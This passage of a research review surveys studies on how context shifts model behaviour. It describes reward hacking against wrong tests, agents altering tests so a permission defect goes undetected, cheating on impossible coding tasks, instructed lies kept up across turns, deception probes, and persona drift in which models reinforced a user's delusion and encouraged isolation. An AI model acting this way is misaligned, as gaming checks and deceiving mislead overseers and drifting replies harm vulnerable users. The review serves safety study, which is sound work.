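A model can also damage its work by following bad feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for competition problems and revise them up to eight times. After each attempt, the model received one test that its program had failed. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests. The model couldn't edit the tests, so it could pass the two wrong ones only by making its program wrong. The researchers measured correctness with separate hidden tests.

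| Model | First program correct | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B after COBALT training | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B after COBALT training with wrong tests | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

The falls are net figures, so they understate how many correct programs the models spoiled if the models also repaired some faulty ones. Chen and colleagues separately counted revisions that made a program pass a wrong test it had just failed, provided the new program also passed all the correct visible tests. GPT-5 made 879 such revisions in 294 of its 2,944 runs, and Claude made 698 in 297 of its runs. Both did this in about one run in ten, usually more than once. The count includes these revisions whether or not the earlier program was correct,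 so it doesn't give an exact rate for correct programs either.

GPT-5's results show that hacks can recur without one making the next more likely. Its share of correct programs fell to 71.4% after the first revision, rose to 79.7% after the second and fell to 73.4% after the third. According to Chen and colleagues, it tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last, so a correct test often reversed the errors caused by an earlier wrong one. Claude's errors more often built on each other, and its accuracy fell over most of the run.

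Not all of this is clearly reward hacking. Some cases are, such as when a model added a special rule that 0 is prime to a program for identifying prime numbers because an incorrect test required it. But in most of the models, the largest group of cases was programs that solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. Chen and colleagues think these models often concluded that they had misread the task. A failed test is normally good evidence of a mistake, so their response to it is more like giving too much weight to a user's false claim than like opening an answer file.

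### How far training helped

COBALT trains models on this kind of work by storing partial runs, having the model write only the next program, and rewarding the model according to the tests. Ordinary COBALT training, together with an earlier round of fine-tuning, made models better at programming but also more likely to follow wrong tests. Hacking revisions rose from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 in R1-Distill 8B. In Qwen, the number of revisions that wrote the wrong answer directly into the program rose from 73 to 435.

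Qwen's first programs were correct 47.0% of the time, up from 38.7% before the training. A better programmer has more opportunities to hack by this definition, because the revised program must still pass the correct visible tests, but this improvement is far too small to explain almost four times as many hacks. The training probably made the model rely more on test results in general.

The researchers then added stored runs with wrong test results to the training data, while still rewarding programs that were actually correct. The number of hacking revisions fell from 855 to 85 in Qwen and from 196 to 119 in R1-Distill. Qwen's accuracy now rose over the eight revisions despite the wrong tests, but R1-Distill's still ended slightly below where it started.

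With the extra data, Qwen still responded to correct feedback. On problems with only correct tests, its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 58.5% over eight revisions, about the same gain as without that data. By contrast, when Shapira and colleagues removed weights that supported sycophancy, their models also became less responsive to correct information. Training on good and bad feedback together may teach a model to tell them apart, which weakening its response to feedback cannot do.

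The evidence for this is still narrow. The wrong tests in training had the same kind of error as those in the evaluation, so the model might have learned to recognise swapped outputs specifically. The extra data also gave it more training overall. Its final accuracy on a separate programming benchmark was slightly lower with the extra data (37.4% compared with 38.0%).

### Examples and rules from earlier work

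There seems to be no published study in which the context contains dozens of hacks written by someone other than the model, as in Bigelow and colleagues' tests of dark traits. The nearest is *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a history of legitimate repairs that would be cheating in other circumstances.

In these repairs, the code was correct and locked, but its test was out of date, so the correct response was to update the test. After ten such sessions, an agent began a new one with either the raw transcript of the earlier work or notes it had written. The notes often contained a rule that when a test conflicts with locked code, the agent should update the test. In the 50 new tasks, the test was correct and the locked code had a defect, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The correct response was now to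 leave the test failing and report the problem.

In 82% of attempts with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect. The rate was 3% without any memory and 1% with the raw transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same pattern, at 41% with notes, 5% without memory and 1% with the transcript. Of the five Claude models in the main experiments, the transcripts clearly affected only Sonnet 4.6, raising its rate from 11% to 45%. The notes had a larger effect even on that model, raising its rate to 78%.

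For most of these models, ten examples of editing a test had almost no effect, but a short rule drawn from them had a large one. Memory profiles had a similar advantage over raw conversation histories in the experiments on sycophancy. The rule probably worked better because the agents treated their notes as instructions, whereas the belief-dynamics formula describes a gradual build-up of evidence about a character. The results also don't follow a smooth curve as the number of sessions grows. A single session took both Sonnet models above 50%, while Opus 4.8 fell from 41% after ten sessions to 18% after fifteen. With only six sets of notes for each number of sessions, the wording of a few notes could account for much of this.

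The notes also affected tasks that differed more from the original repairs. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the legitimate repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points and Claude Fable 5's by only 1, from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues counted any run that reached 300 messages as not cheating, and memory changed how often runs reached that limit. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 60% to 95%, so the limit doesn't explain the increase.

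The transcripts had a weak effect, but examples of real hacks might have a stronger one. The transcripts gave a good reason for every edit, and a model that read them carefully could see that the reason no longer applied. Real hacks would lack such a reason, so they would be stronger evidence of an agent that cheats. To test this, a researcher could fill the context with up to 100 hacks by other agents, each using a different shortcut, then set a new task with a shortcut that none of them used, so that the model couldn't simply copy one. A context with the same number of honest solutions would control for length. The results would also help interpret long coding sessions, in which a model's own shortcuts accumulate without anyone choosing them.

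## False answers and lies as examples

Some models in the checklist experiment confirmed checks they had never made, without having seen anyone else lie. Whether examples of lying make a model less honest is a separate question, and it is hard to test because the same false answer can have different causes. If an assistant's earlier turn says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, the assistant may have been mistaken, it may have known that the answer is Canberra, or someone may have instructed it to deceive.

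*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, separates lies from mistakes by comparing what a model states with what it believes. A statement that contradicts the model's belief is a lie, while a false statement that matches the belief is a mistake. By this standard, a list of wrong answers may show only that the speaker is unreliable, and an instruction to deceive mainly tests obedience. Only statements the speaker knows to be false are direct evidence of dishonesty, but most of the experiments used wrong answers or instructions to deceive.

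### Wrong labels and the heads that copy them

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested how false examples affect 11 older models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They gave the models up to 40 labelled examples from 14 text-classification datasets. In the false lists they swapped the labels consistently, so that every business story might carry the label "sport". After 40 such examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than after 40 correct ones. Random labels lowered it by only 15 points. GPT-J also gave the swapped label about twice as often as it did without examples, so it was following the swap and not just making random errors.

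To find where in the network this happens, Halawi and colleagues converted the results of the model's earlier layers into predictions. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a prediction. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. From around layer 13 in GPT-J, it improved with true examples and fell with false ones. Stopping the model after layer 16 raised its accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered its accuracy with true ones only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

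The model's false answers come only partly from late layers overriding a correct answer formed earlier. At layer 16, the gap between true and false examples was already 16 points, more than half its final size. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers gained less than one point.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier passage like the current one and make whatever followed it more likely. The researchers looked for heads that, given a new item, attended to the labels of earlier items from the same true class. They used a toy dataset in which, for example, vegetables had the label "sport". They then set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This reduced the gap between true and false examples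 by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets and did little harm when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads had hardly any benefit.

Most of the gap therefore remained, and when only half of the labels were wrong, removing the same heads closed just 15% of it. The experiment is also weak evidence about lying, because a consistent swap could be a new naming rule. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on film reviews, the early layers no longer did better than chance, so the ordinary meaning of the labels evidently mattered. That counts against the simplest version of the naming-rule explanation, but the model may still have seen the examples as errors, a game or a code.

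Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, later found heads that apply a rule instead of copying an answer. They gave models addition problems whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In their main evaluation, the answer to the test problem never appeared among the examples, so copying couldn't produce it. In Gemma 2 9B, the early layers seem to work out the correct answer. When an example's answer differs from the correct one, one group of heads registers the difference, and a second group later applies it to the new problem.

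With 16 examples, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the output of six heads with what the same heads had produced after correct sums, and the model got every sum right. Gemma had apparently computed the true answer and then changed it. This resembles lying, but a person solving a number puzzle does the same without deceiving anyone.

Removing such heads to make a model truthful would also weaken its other abilities. The same six heads help Gemma with simple ciphers and with addition in base 8, and *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that ordinary learning from examples depends on induction heads. Removing them might also fail to stop false claims from spreading. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy word for word while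 others copy meaning. When they disabled the word-for-word heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. They didn't test false claims, but a model could presumably paraphrase those too.

### After an instructed lie

*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models maintain a deceptive answer in later turns. The researchers instructed five models to deceive and to keep later answers consistent with the deception. The 600 questions covered trivia, translation and mathematics, and the researchers counted a wrong answer as deceptive only if the model answered correctly without the instruction. After a deceptive answer, they set an unrelated task and then asked a follow-up question. The table gives results for four models that received the instruction in the system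 prompt. Each percentage is a share of the cases counted in the column before it.

| Model | First answer deceptive | Follow-up also deceptive | Follow-up consistent with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 73% | 88% |
| o1 | 71% | 91% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80% | 7% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 8% | 52% |

The 88% for GPT-4o covers only deceptive follow-ups. GPT-4o consistently kept up 64% of all its first lies, and o1 kept up 69%, compared with 3% for Gemini and 4% for Llama.

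GPT-4o and o1 may have kept deceiving because the instruction to tell the first lie was still in their context, so their results don't show that one lie leads to another. The results for Gemini and Llama are more informative. These models mostly stopped deceiving even though their context contained both the instruction and their own lie, so a single lie evidently had little effect on them. However, many follow-up questions required the model to build on its earlier false answer, and Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that this reasoning was too difficult for some models. All of these models are also old.

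A researcher could separate obedience to the instruction from the effect of the lie by deleting the instruction and keeping the lie, or by keeping the instruction and replacing the lie with a true answer. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) did vary the answers that followed a lie. After a model had lied, the researchers had to add about 15 correct answers before it lied in fewer than 10% of its replies to further questions. They had designed these conversations to produce a first lie, so whatever prompted that lie may also have prompted the later ones.

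### Whether deception is one thing inside a model

If a model represented all deception in the same way, examples of one kind of lie might make every other kind more likely. Researchers have looked for a shared representation with probes, which read a model's activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations as it processed the same true statements under instructions to be honest or to deceive. The researchers left out the last few tokens, so the probes had to detect the effect of the instruction rather than the falsity of a statement.

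The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when they picked the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

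The last figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results, but chance can't explain all of the gain. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On MASK questions about facts that the model knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one case, Gemma was playing a company spokesperson and gave a truthful but damaging answer, which the probe flagged as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting a departure from the assigned role.

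Other detectors also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on one form of feigned inability recognised another, but those trained on factual lies didn't generalise to role-play. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that when a prompt had caused the lying, detectors worked better on more capable models. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training.

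There is also evidence that different kinds of deception have something in common. Natarajan and colleagues found that six of their probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave closely correlated scores. They acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a general intent to deceive. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly. Probes trained on examples of models instructed to be honest or deceptive could also detect these falsehoods. However, the researchers chose the wording of the training instructions based on results from their evaluation data, so the transfer may be weaker than it looks.

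A detector's failure doesn't prove that a model produces different lies in different ways. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that the best kind of direction for detecting deception in Llama 3.1 8B differed from the best kind for steering it. A probe may therefore detect a side effect of deception and miss the cause. Deception probably has some common internal signal, but nobody has found one that reliably identifies every kind of lie.

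### The missing experiment

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to fill a context with lies that nobody asked for and then measure honesty on unrelated questions, so the evidence on deception is thinner than on the other traits.

Casademunt and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but with truthful examples instead of false ones. They gave the censored models 16 truthful answers to general questions, which the models had written, and then asked about censored subjects. The answers became more honest in two smaller Qwen models and in three much larger models, including DeepSeek R1. But examples of random chat unrelated to truthfulness also made the smaller models noticeably more honest. The researchers think most of the effect came from filling the context, which may weaken the habit of censorship. The effect peaked at 16 examples.

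False statements about one subject in a model's context don't necessarily make it much less accurate on others. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 a replayed conversation in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about those claims fell from 77.8% to zero, but its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. This was one conversation, and Gemma may have treated it as role-play.

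Fine-tuning may have broader effects. After Vaugrante and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 100 misleading trivia answers, its average toxicity score on provocative questions rose from 0.18 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, and training on 100 correct answers might also have weakened its safeguards.

A direct test of lying in context would need examples in which the assistant clearly knows the truth. In one context, the assistant would see a log of a program failing its tests and tell the user that the program passed. In a second, it would make the same false statement, but because a faulty log recorded the tests as passed, it would be honestly mistaken. Two more contexts, one with honest reports and one with ordinary chat, would control for length and for the effect that Casademunt and colleagues found. None of the four contexts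 would contain an instruction to deceive.

The researcher would then give the model new situations where lying would help it, such as describing a used car or reporting on its own unfinished work. If it lied more often after the deliberate lies than after the honest mistakes, the difference could not come from false statements alone. As with the dark traits, a few plain factual questions would help show whether the model had only learned to give wrong answers.

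The researcher would also have to check what the model believes after reading the examples. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model may hold different beliefs while playing a role, in which case contradicting its earlier answer isn't a lie. The researcher could present the statement as another model's work and ask whether it is true, since the censored models could often recognise their own false answers when shown them this way. Each question would need several runs, because every model that took the MASK test ten times looked less honest when a single lie in those runs counted against it. The number of examples should range from none to at least 128, and the new situations should call for several kinds of lie, from concealment to fabrication.

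## Drift away from the assistant persona in emotional and philosophical conversations

A model can also drift from its usual persona in an ordinary conversation that contains no lies, hacks or invented biography. This worries developers because it may happen when a user is most vulnerable. OpenAI described a related problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct a person in crisis to a helpline at first but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the safeguards weaken.

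In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure drift from the assistant persona using the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wanted to know how far a model is from its default persona at each turn, and which conversations move it.

### From 275 roles to one direction

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost, and five instructions for playing each one. Every model answered the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, adopted it partly while still speaking as an AI, or didn't adopt it. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in a role's answers, so that they could treat each role as a point in activation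 space.

They next looked for the direction along which these points varied most. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The order of the roles along this direction was very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's ordinary answers lay almost at the consultants' end, but were nearer the middle on the other main directions.

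The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction. At each layer, Lu and colleagues calculated:

v = mean activations of default answers − mean activations of fully role-played answers

The default answers came from the same 240 questions, with either no instruction or an instruction to behave normally, so the subject matter should largely cancel out. A high score along v means that an answer resembles the assistant's usual ones. A low score doesn't show which character has replaced the assistant, since an angel and a demon score about the same.

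Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it called itself Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, whatever the question. Steering towards the assistant made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous role.

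Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. The researchers took the axes from post-trained Gemma and Llama models and used them to steer the corresponding base models, which had never been trained to act as assistants. The base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects and refines a character the model already learned in pre-training.

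### Four kinds of conversation

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play human users. They wrote five user profiles for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. With 20 topics per profile, this gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under test had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged its activations over the conversations in a domain and calculated the score along the axis.

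In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most when discussing AI subjectivity. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because it was following the user's request for a particular literary voice.

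Length alone can't explain these results, because the coding conversations had the same limit of 15 turns. But 15 turns is short for coding work, and *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in much longer coding sessions.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful, and had them talk to each other. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less within eight rounds and gradually adopted the other copy's.

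Li and colleagues suggested that the model's attention to its instructions was weakening. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply between turns. Their method for strengthening attention to the system prompt kept the models to their instructions with less loss of performance than two alternatives. But Lu and colleagues' models had no system prompt, and fading attention to the start of a conversation should affect coding as much as philosophy.

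The two studies also measure different kinds of drift. Li and colleagues measured how well a model keeps to an assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later research in which models that stopped following constraints of this kind returned to their default behaviour. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, models drifted away from that default.

The simulated users weaken the evidence because their instructions said they were playing a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior". All four domains had this instruction, but a user discussing machine consciousness has many more ways to follow it than one fixing a program. One of the philosophical profiles was a media artist who treats conversations with AI as "collaborative world-building", which practically invites the model to play along. People inspected all the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues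 acknowledge that real conversations may differ. The three models are also well behind today's best, and none reasoned before answering.

A lower score isn't necessarily a fault either, since a kind reply to someone in distress may reasonably sound less like a consultant. To test the link with harm, the researchers gave Qwen and the other models 2,750 openings that assigned a role, then followed each with harmful questions. The score after the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models rarely gave harmful answers when they scored near the assistant end, but sometimes did when they scored far from it, depending on the role.

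### The latest message and the history behind it

The most informative result in the paper is evidence against a gradual drift from the assistant persona in emotional and philosophical conversations. The average curves do suggest a gradual drift, and Anthropic's own summary of the research says these conversations made models "steadily drift away" from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages (lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning) to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe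 its experiences and pressure to reflect on its own nature were associated with positions farther from that end.

The researchers found that a message's content predicted the model's position better than it predicted the model's movement. If each message pushed the model a certain distance and the pushes added up, the content should predict the movement better, because the position would also depend on all the earlier pushes.

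The results look much more like those of a model whose position depends only on the latest message. In such a model, the movement between two replies depends on the difference between the two messages that prompted them, but the regression used only the later message. If the effects of successive messages correlate at ρ, the later message can account for at most (1 − ρ)/2 of the variation in movement. For a user who mostly stays on one subject, ρ might be 0.8, which gives a maximum of 0.10.

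However, the high R² for position may partly reflect the subject of the whole conversation. Messages about code and messages about consciousness have clearly different embeddings, and the model's average position also differs between those domains. Steady drift could also be too small to see among large swings from one turn to the next. A better analysis would predict position within each domain and test whether including the previous turn's position improves the prediction.

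The user's latest message may itself reflect earlier turns, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. One message associated with drift began "You're still hedging", which makes sense only as a response to earlier replies. A user may also write something slightly more intimate because the last reply was warm, and receive a warmer reply in return. The conversation could then change a lot over 15 turns even if the model responded only to the latest message each time, because earlier replies would influence what the user wrote next.

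In one of the paper's case studies, a model drifted from the assistant persona and then moved back toward it. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and its score dropped at once. The score recovered as the user asked for practical explanations, although the original instruction was still in the context. Qwen eventually refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying with earlier ones. This change took several ordinary questions, so the latest message may not have been the only influence.

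### The same messages after a longer history

A direct test would keep the recent messages the same and change only what came before them. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) nearly did this in *DelusionEval*, using transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and had newer models reply to each user message, with the original chatbot's earlier replies still in place. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the replies for 16 behaviours, then repeated the test with more of the original conversation before each window.

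The longer history made several behaviours worse. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users at risk rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of the worsening could come from the original chatbot's bad replies, which serve as examples. After adjustment for how often the same behaviour occurred in those replies, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. They also raised the rate of replies that treated the exchange as a personal relationship by about 6 points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

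So the latest message doesn't determine everything. But an effect of 4 points per 100 messages would be hard to see in a conversation of 15 turns, which may be why Lu and colleagues found so little sign of accumulation. The longer versions also left out windows near the start of a conversation, which had too few earlier messages, so the results with long histories may come from a more severe set of cases. Moore and colleagues also don't describe a control with the same amount of unrelated text, and in Jain and colleagues' study, unrelated text was enough to make some models more agreeable.

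Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated how long the influence of a message lasts. They used 390,447 messages from 19 people, apparently much the same transcripts, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a formula for the chatbot's next reply, which in simplified form is:

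log-odds of a delusional reply = baseline + 5.68 × (recent delusional messages from the user) + 1.25 × (recent delusional messages from the chatbot)

A delusional message influences the chatbot less with each turn. The influence of a user's message halves in about half a chatbot turn, while that of the chatbot's own message takes about two and a half turns to halve. By these estimates, two turns later the user's message adds only about 0.3 to the log-odds, compared with about 0.7 for the chatbot's own message. Mehta and colleagues measured how much the user and the chatbot each influenced themselves and the other. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of these four effects.

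The two sets of results would be consistent if the user's latest message had the most influence on the next reply, while the chatbot's own earlier replies kept the conversation going in the same direction over a longer stretch. But the estimates show only which messages tend to follow which. If both speakers keep returning to the same delusion because it is the topic of the conversation, the chatbot's earlier replies will predict its later ones even if they don't cause them.

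### When two models talk to each other

Conversations between models have no human user, so any drift must come from the models and the opening prompt. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, using either two copies of the same model or two different models. They converted the replies into embeddings and tracked how the embeddings changed.

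Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model talk to each other. Conversations from different models started in much the same place, then moved apart. Each model's conversations kept settling in their own region, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The same thing happened when the copies had no assigned side in the debate, and when the researchers repeated some of the conversations.

Different models also pulled each other towards their own regions. Let s be the point where a model ends when it talks to itself, p the point where its partner ends when the partner talks to itself, and m the point where the model ends when the two talk to each other. The pull on the model is:

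α = (m − s)·(p − s) / |p − s|²

A value of 0 means the model moved no closer to its partner's usual endpoint, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, at 0.27, and moved its partner more than it moved itself in all five of its pairings, though only barely with Qwen 3.5. Its partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, at 0.67, but the published list of pairings includes it only once, with GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence that it is unusually easy to influence. All the models also moved in directions unrelated to their partner, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two usual endpoints.

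Ko and Geiping also review a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other. This loop would not need a long memory, because each reply only has to go a little further than the last message.

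Loops like this don't always lead to extremes. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic without assigned sides, their stated opinions settled at levels typical of each model. It is unclear whether an attractor departs from the model's character or expresses it. Claude's comments on the conversation may be what Claude does when it has no task. Ko and Geiping measured the text but not the activations, so their results don't show where these conversations would fall on the Assistant Axis.

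### Delusion and isolation in individual conversations

Lu and colleagues also examined a few conversations in which drift led to plainly bad replies. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting, and Qwen's score fell. When the user said their family was worried, Qwen reassured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality and later called them a pioneer.

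In two other conversations, the user was lonely or distressed. Qwen promised one user that it would always be there and supported their plan to withdraw from other people. Llama told another that it had never met anyone like them, then encouraged their withdrawal and missed signs of a crisis. The scores fell slowly in both conversations.

These examples show that drift and harmful replies can occur together, but not how often they do. The researchers chose the cases, and a person or a model played each user in a way that might lead to worrying replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes real users with similar experiences, who formed romantic attachments to chatbots or believed they had discovered fantastical technologies with them. Conversations in which the chatbots used certain tactics were about twice as long as others, although people who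 were already deeply involved may have prompted more of these tactics.

Giving in to pressure, rather than a change of persona, might explain the first case. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models often abandon correct answers when a user objects, and this user objected repeatedly. The model might then sound less like the assistant because it had given in. To test whether the model's position on the axis contributes to the bad replies, a researcher has to change that position while keeping the user's messages the same.

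### Holding the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping. Ordinary steering adds the same push to every token, but capping acts only when the score along the axis falls below a threshold. At each chosen layer, it changes the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current score and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit on the score. If τ is 10 and the score is 7, the minimum in the formula is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the score rises to 10. If the score is 12, the minimum is 0 and the score doesn't change.

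The researchers collected scores from 912,000 answers and found that the 25th percentile worked best as the threshold for capping. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. According to the paper, this threshold is close to the average score of the assistant's ordinary answers. If so, capping must also slightly alter many ordinary answers, although Anthropic describes it as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone.

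Capping didn't reduce overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few settings slightly improved some scores. None of these tests covers fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to sound unlike an assistant. Qwen could still take on a role with capping, but capping might worsen performance on more demanding creative tasks.

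The researchers measured the benefit of capping mainly on 1,100 adversarial prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers also used these results to choose which layers to cap and at what threshold, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

The evidence on drift is much weaker, because it comes only from the case studies. With capping, Qwen replied more cautiously to the user who had a theory of AI consciousness, and both models suggested that the isolated users seek contact with other people. Since the user's messages were the same, this is some evidence that the position on the axis helps cause the bad replies. But those messages were written in response to the uncapped model, and a user who had received more careful replies might have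 calmed down or pushed harder. The natural test would be to repeat the 100 conversations per domain with capping and count harmful replies, but Lu and colleagues didn't do this.

OpenAI has relied on training and extra context instead. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Comparing that figure with one for short versions of the same conversations would give a better measure of drift.

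OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of earlier safety-related context, because some risks become clear only over time. On OpenAI's measure, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Cutting the history to prevent drift could therefore do harm, because a model given only the latest message would miss warning signs spread across earlier ones.

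## Changed opinions and manner after long work sessions

When a model is working, most of its context is documents, code, tool results and discussion. This text may change the opinions the model states and how it talks about itself, even though it contains no new character for the model to copy.

### Opinions before and after a task

Geng and colleagues asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked the question again. In the tasks that involved deliberate persuasion, two models from different developers debated for ten rounds, or one tried to change the other's mind with one of five techniques, such as giving information or appealing to empathy. The researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries on which the two models initially disagreed.

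In the other tasks, the model either read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure or researched the work on the web and wrote a report. Nobody argued with it. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. The model answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and nuclear energy before and after the reading or research. The table shows the percentage of opinions and actions that changed.

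| Model | Debate: opinions | Debate: actions | Reading: opinions | Reading: actions | Research: opinions | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
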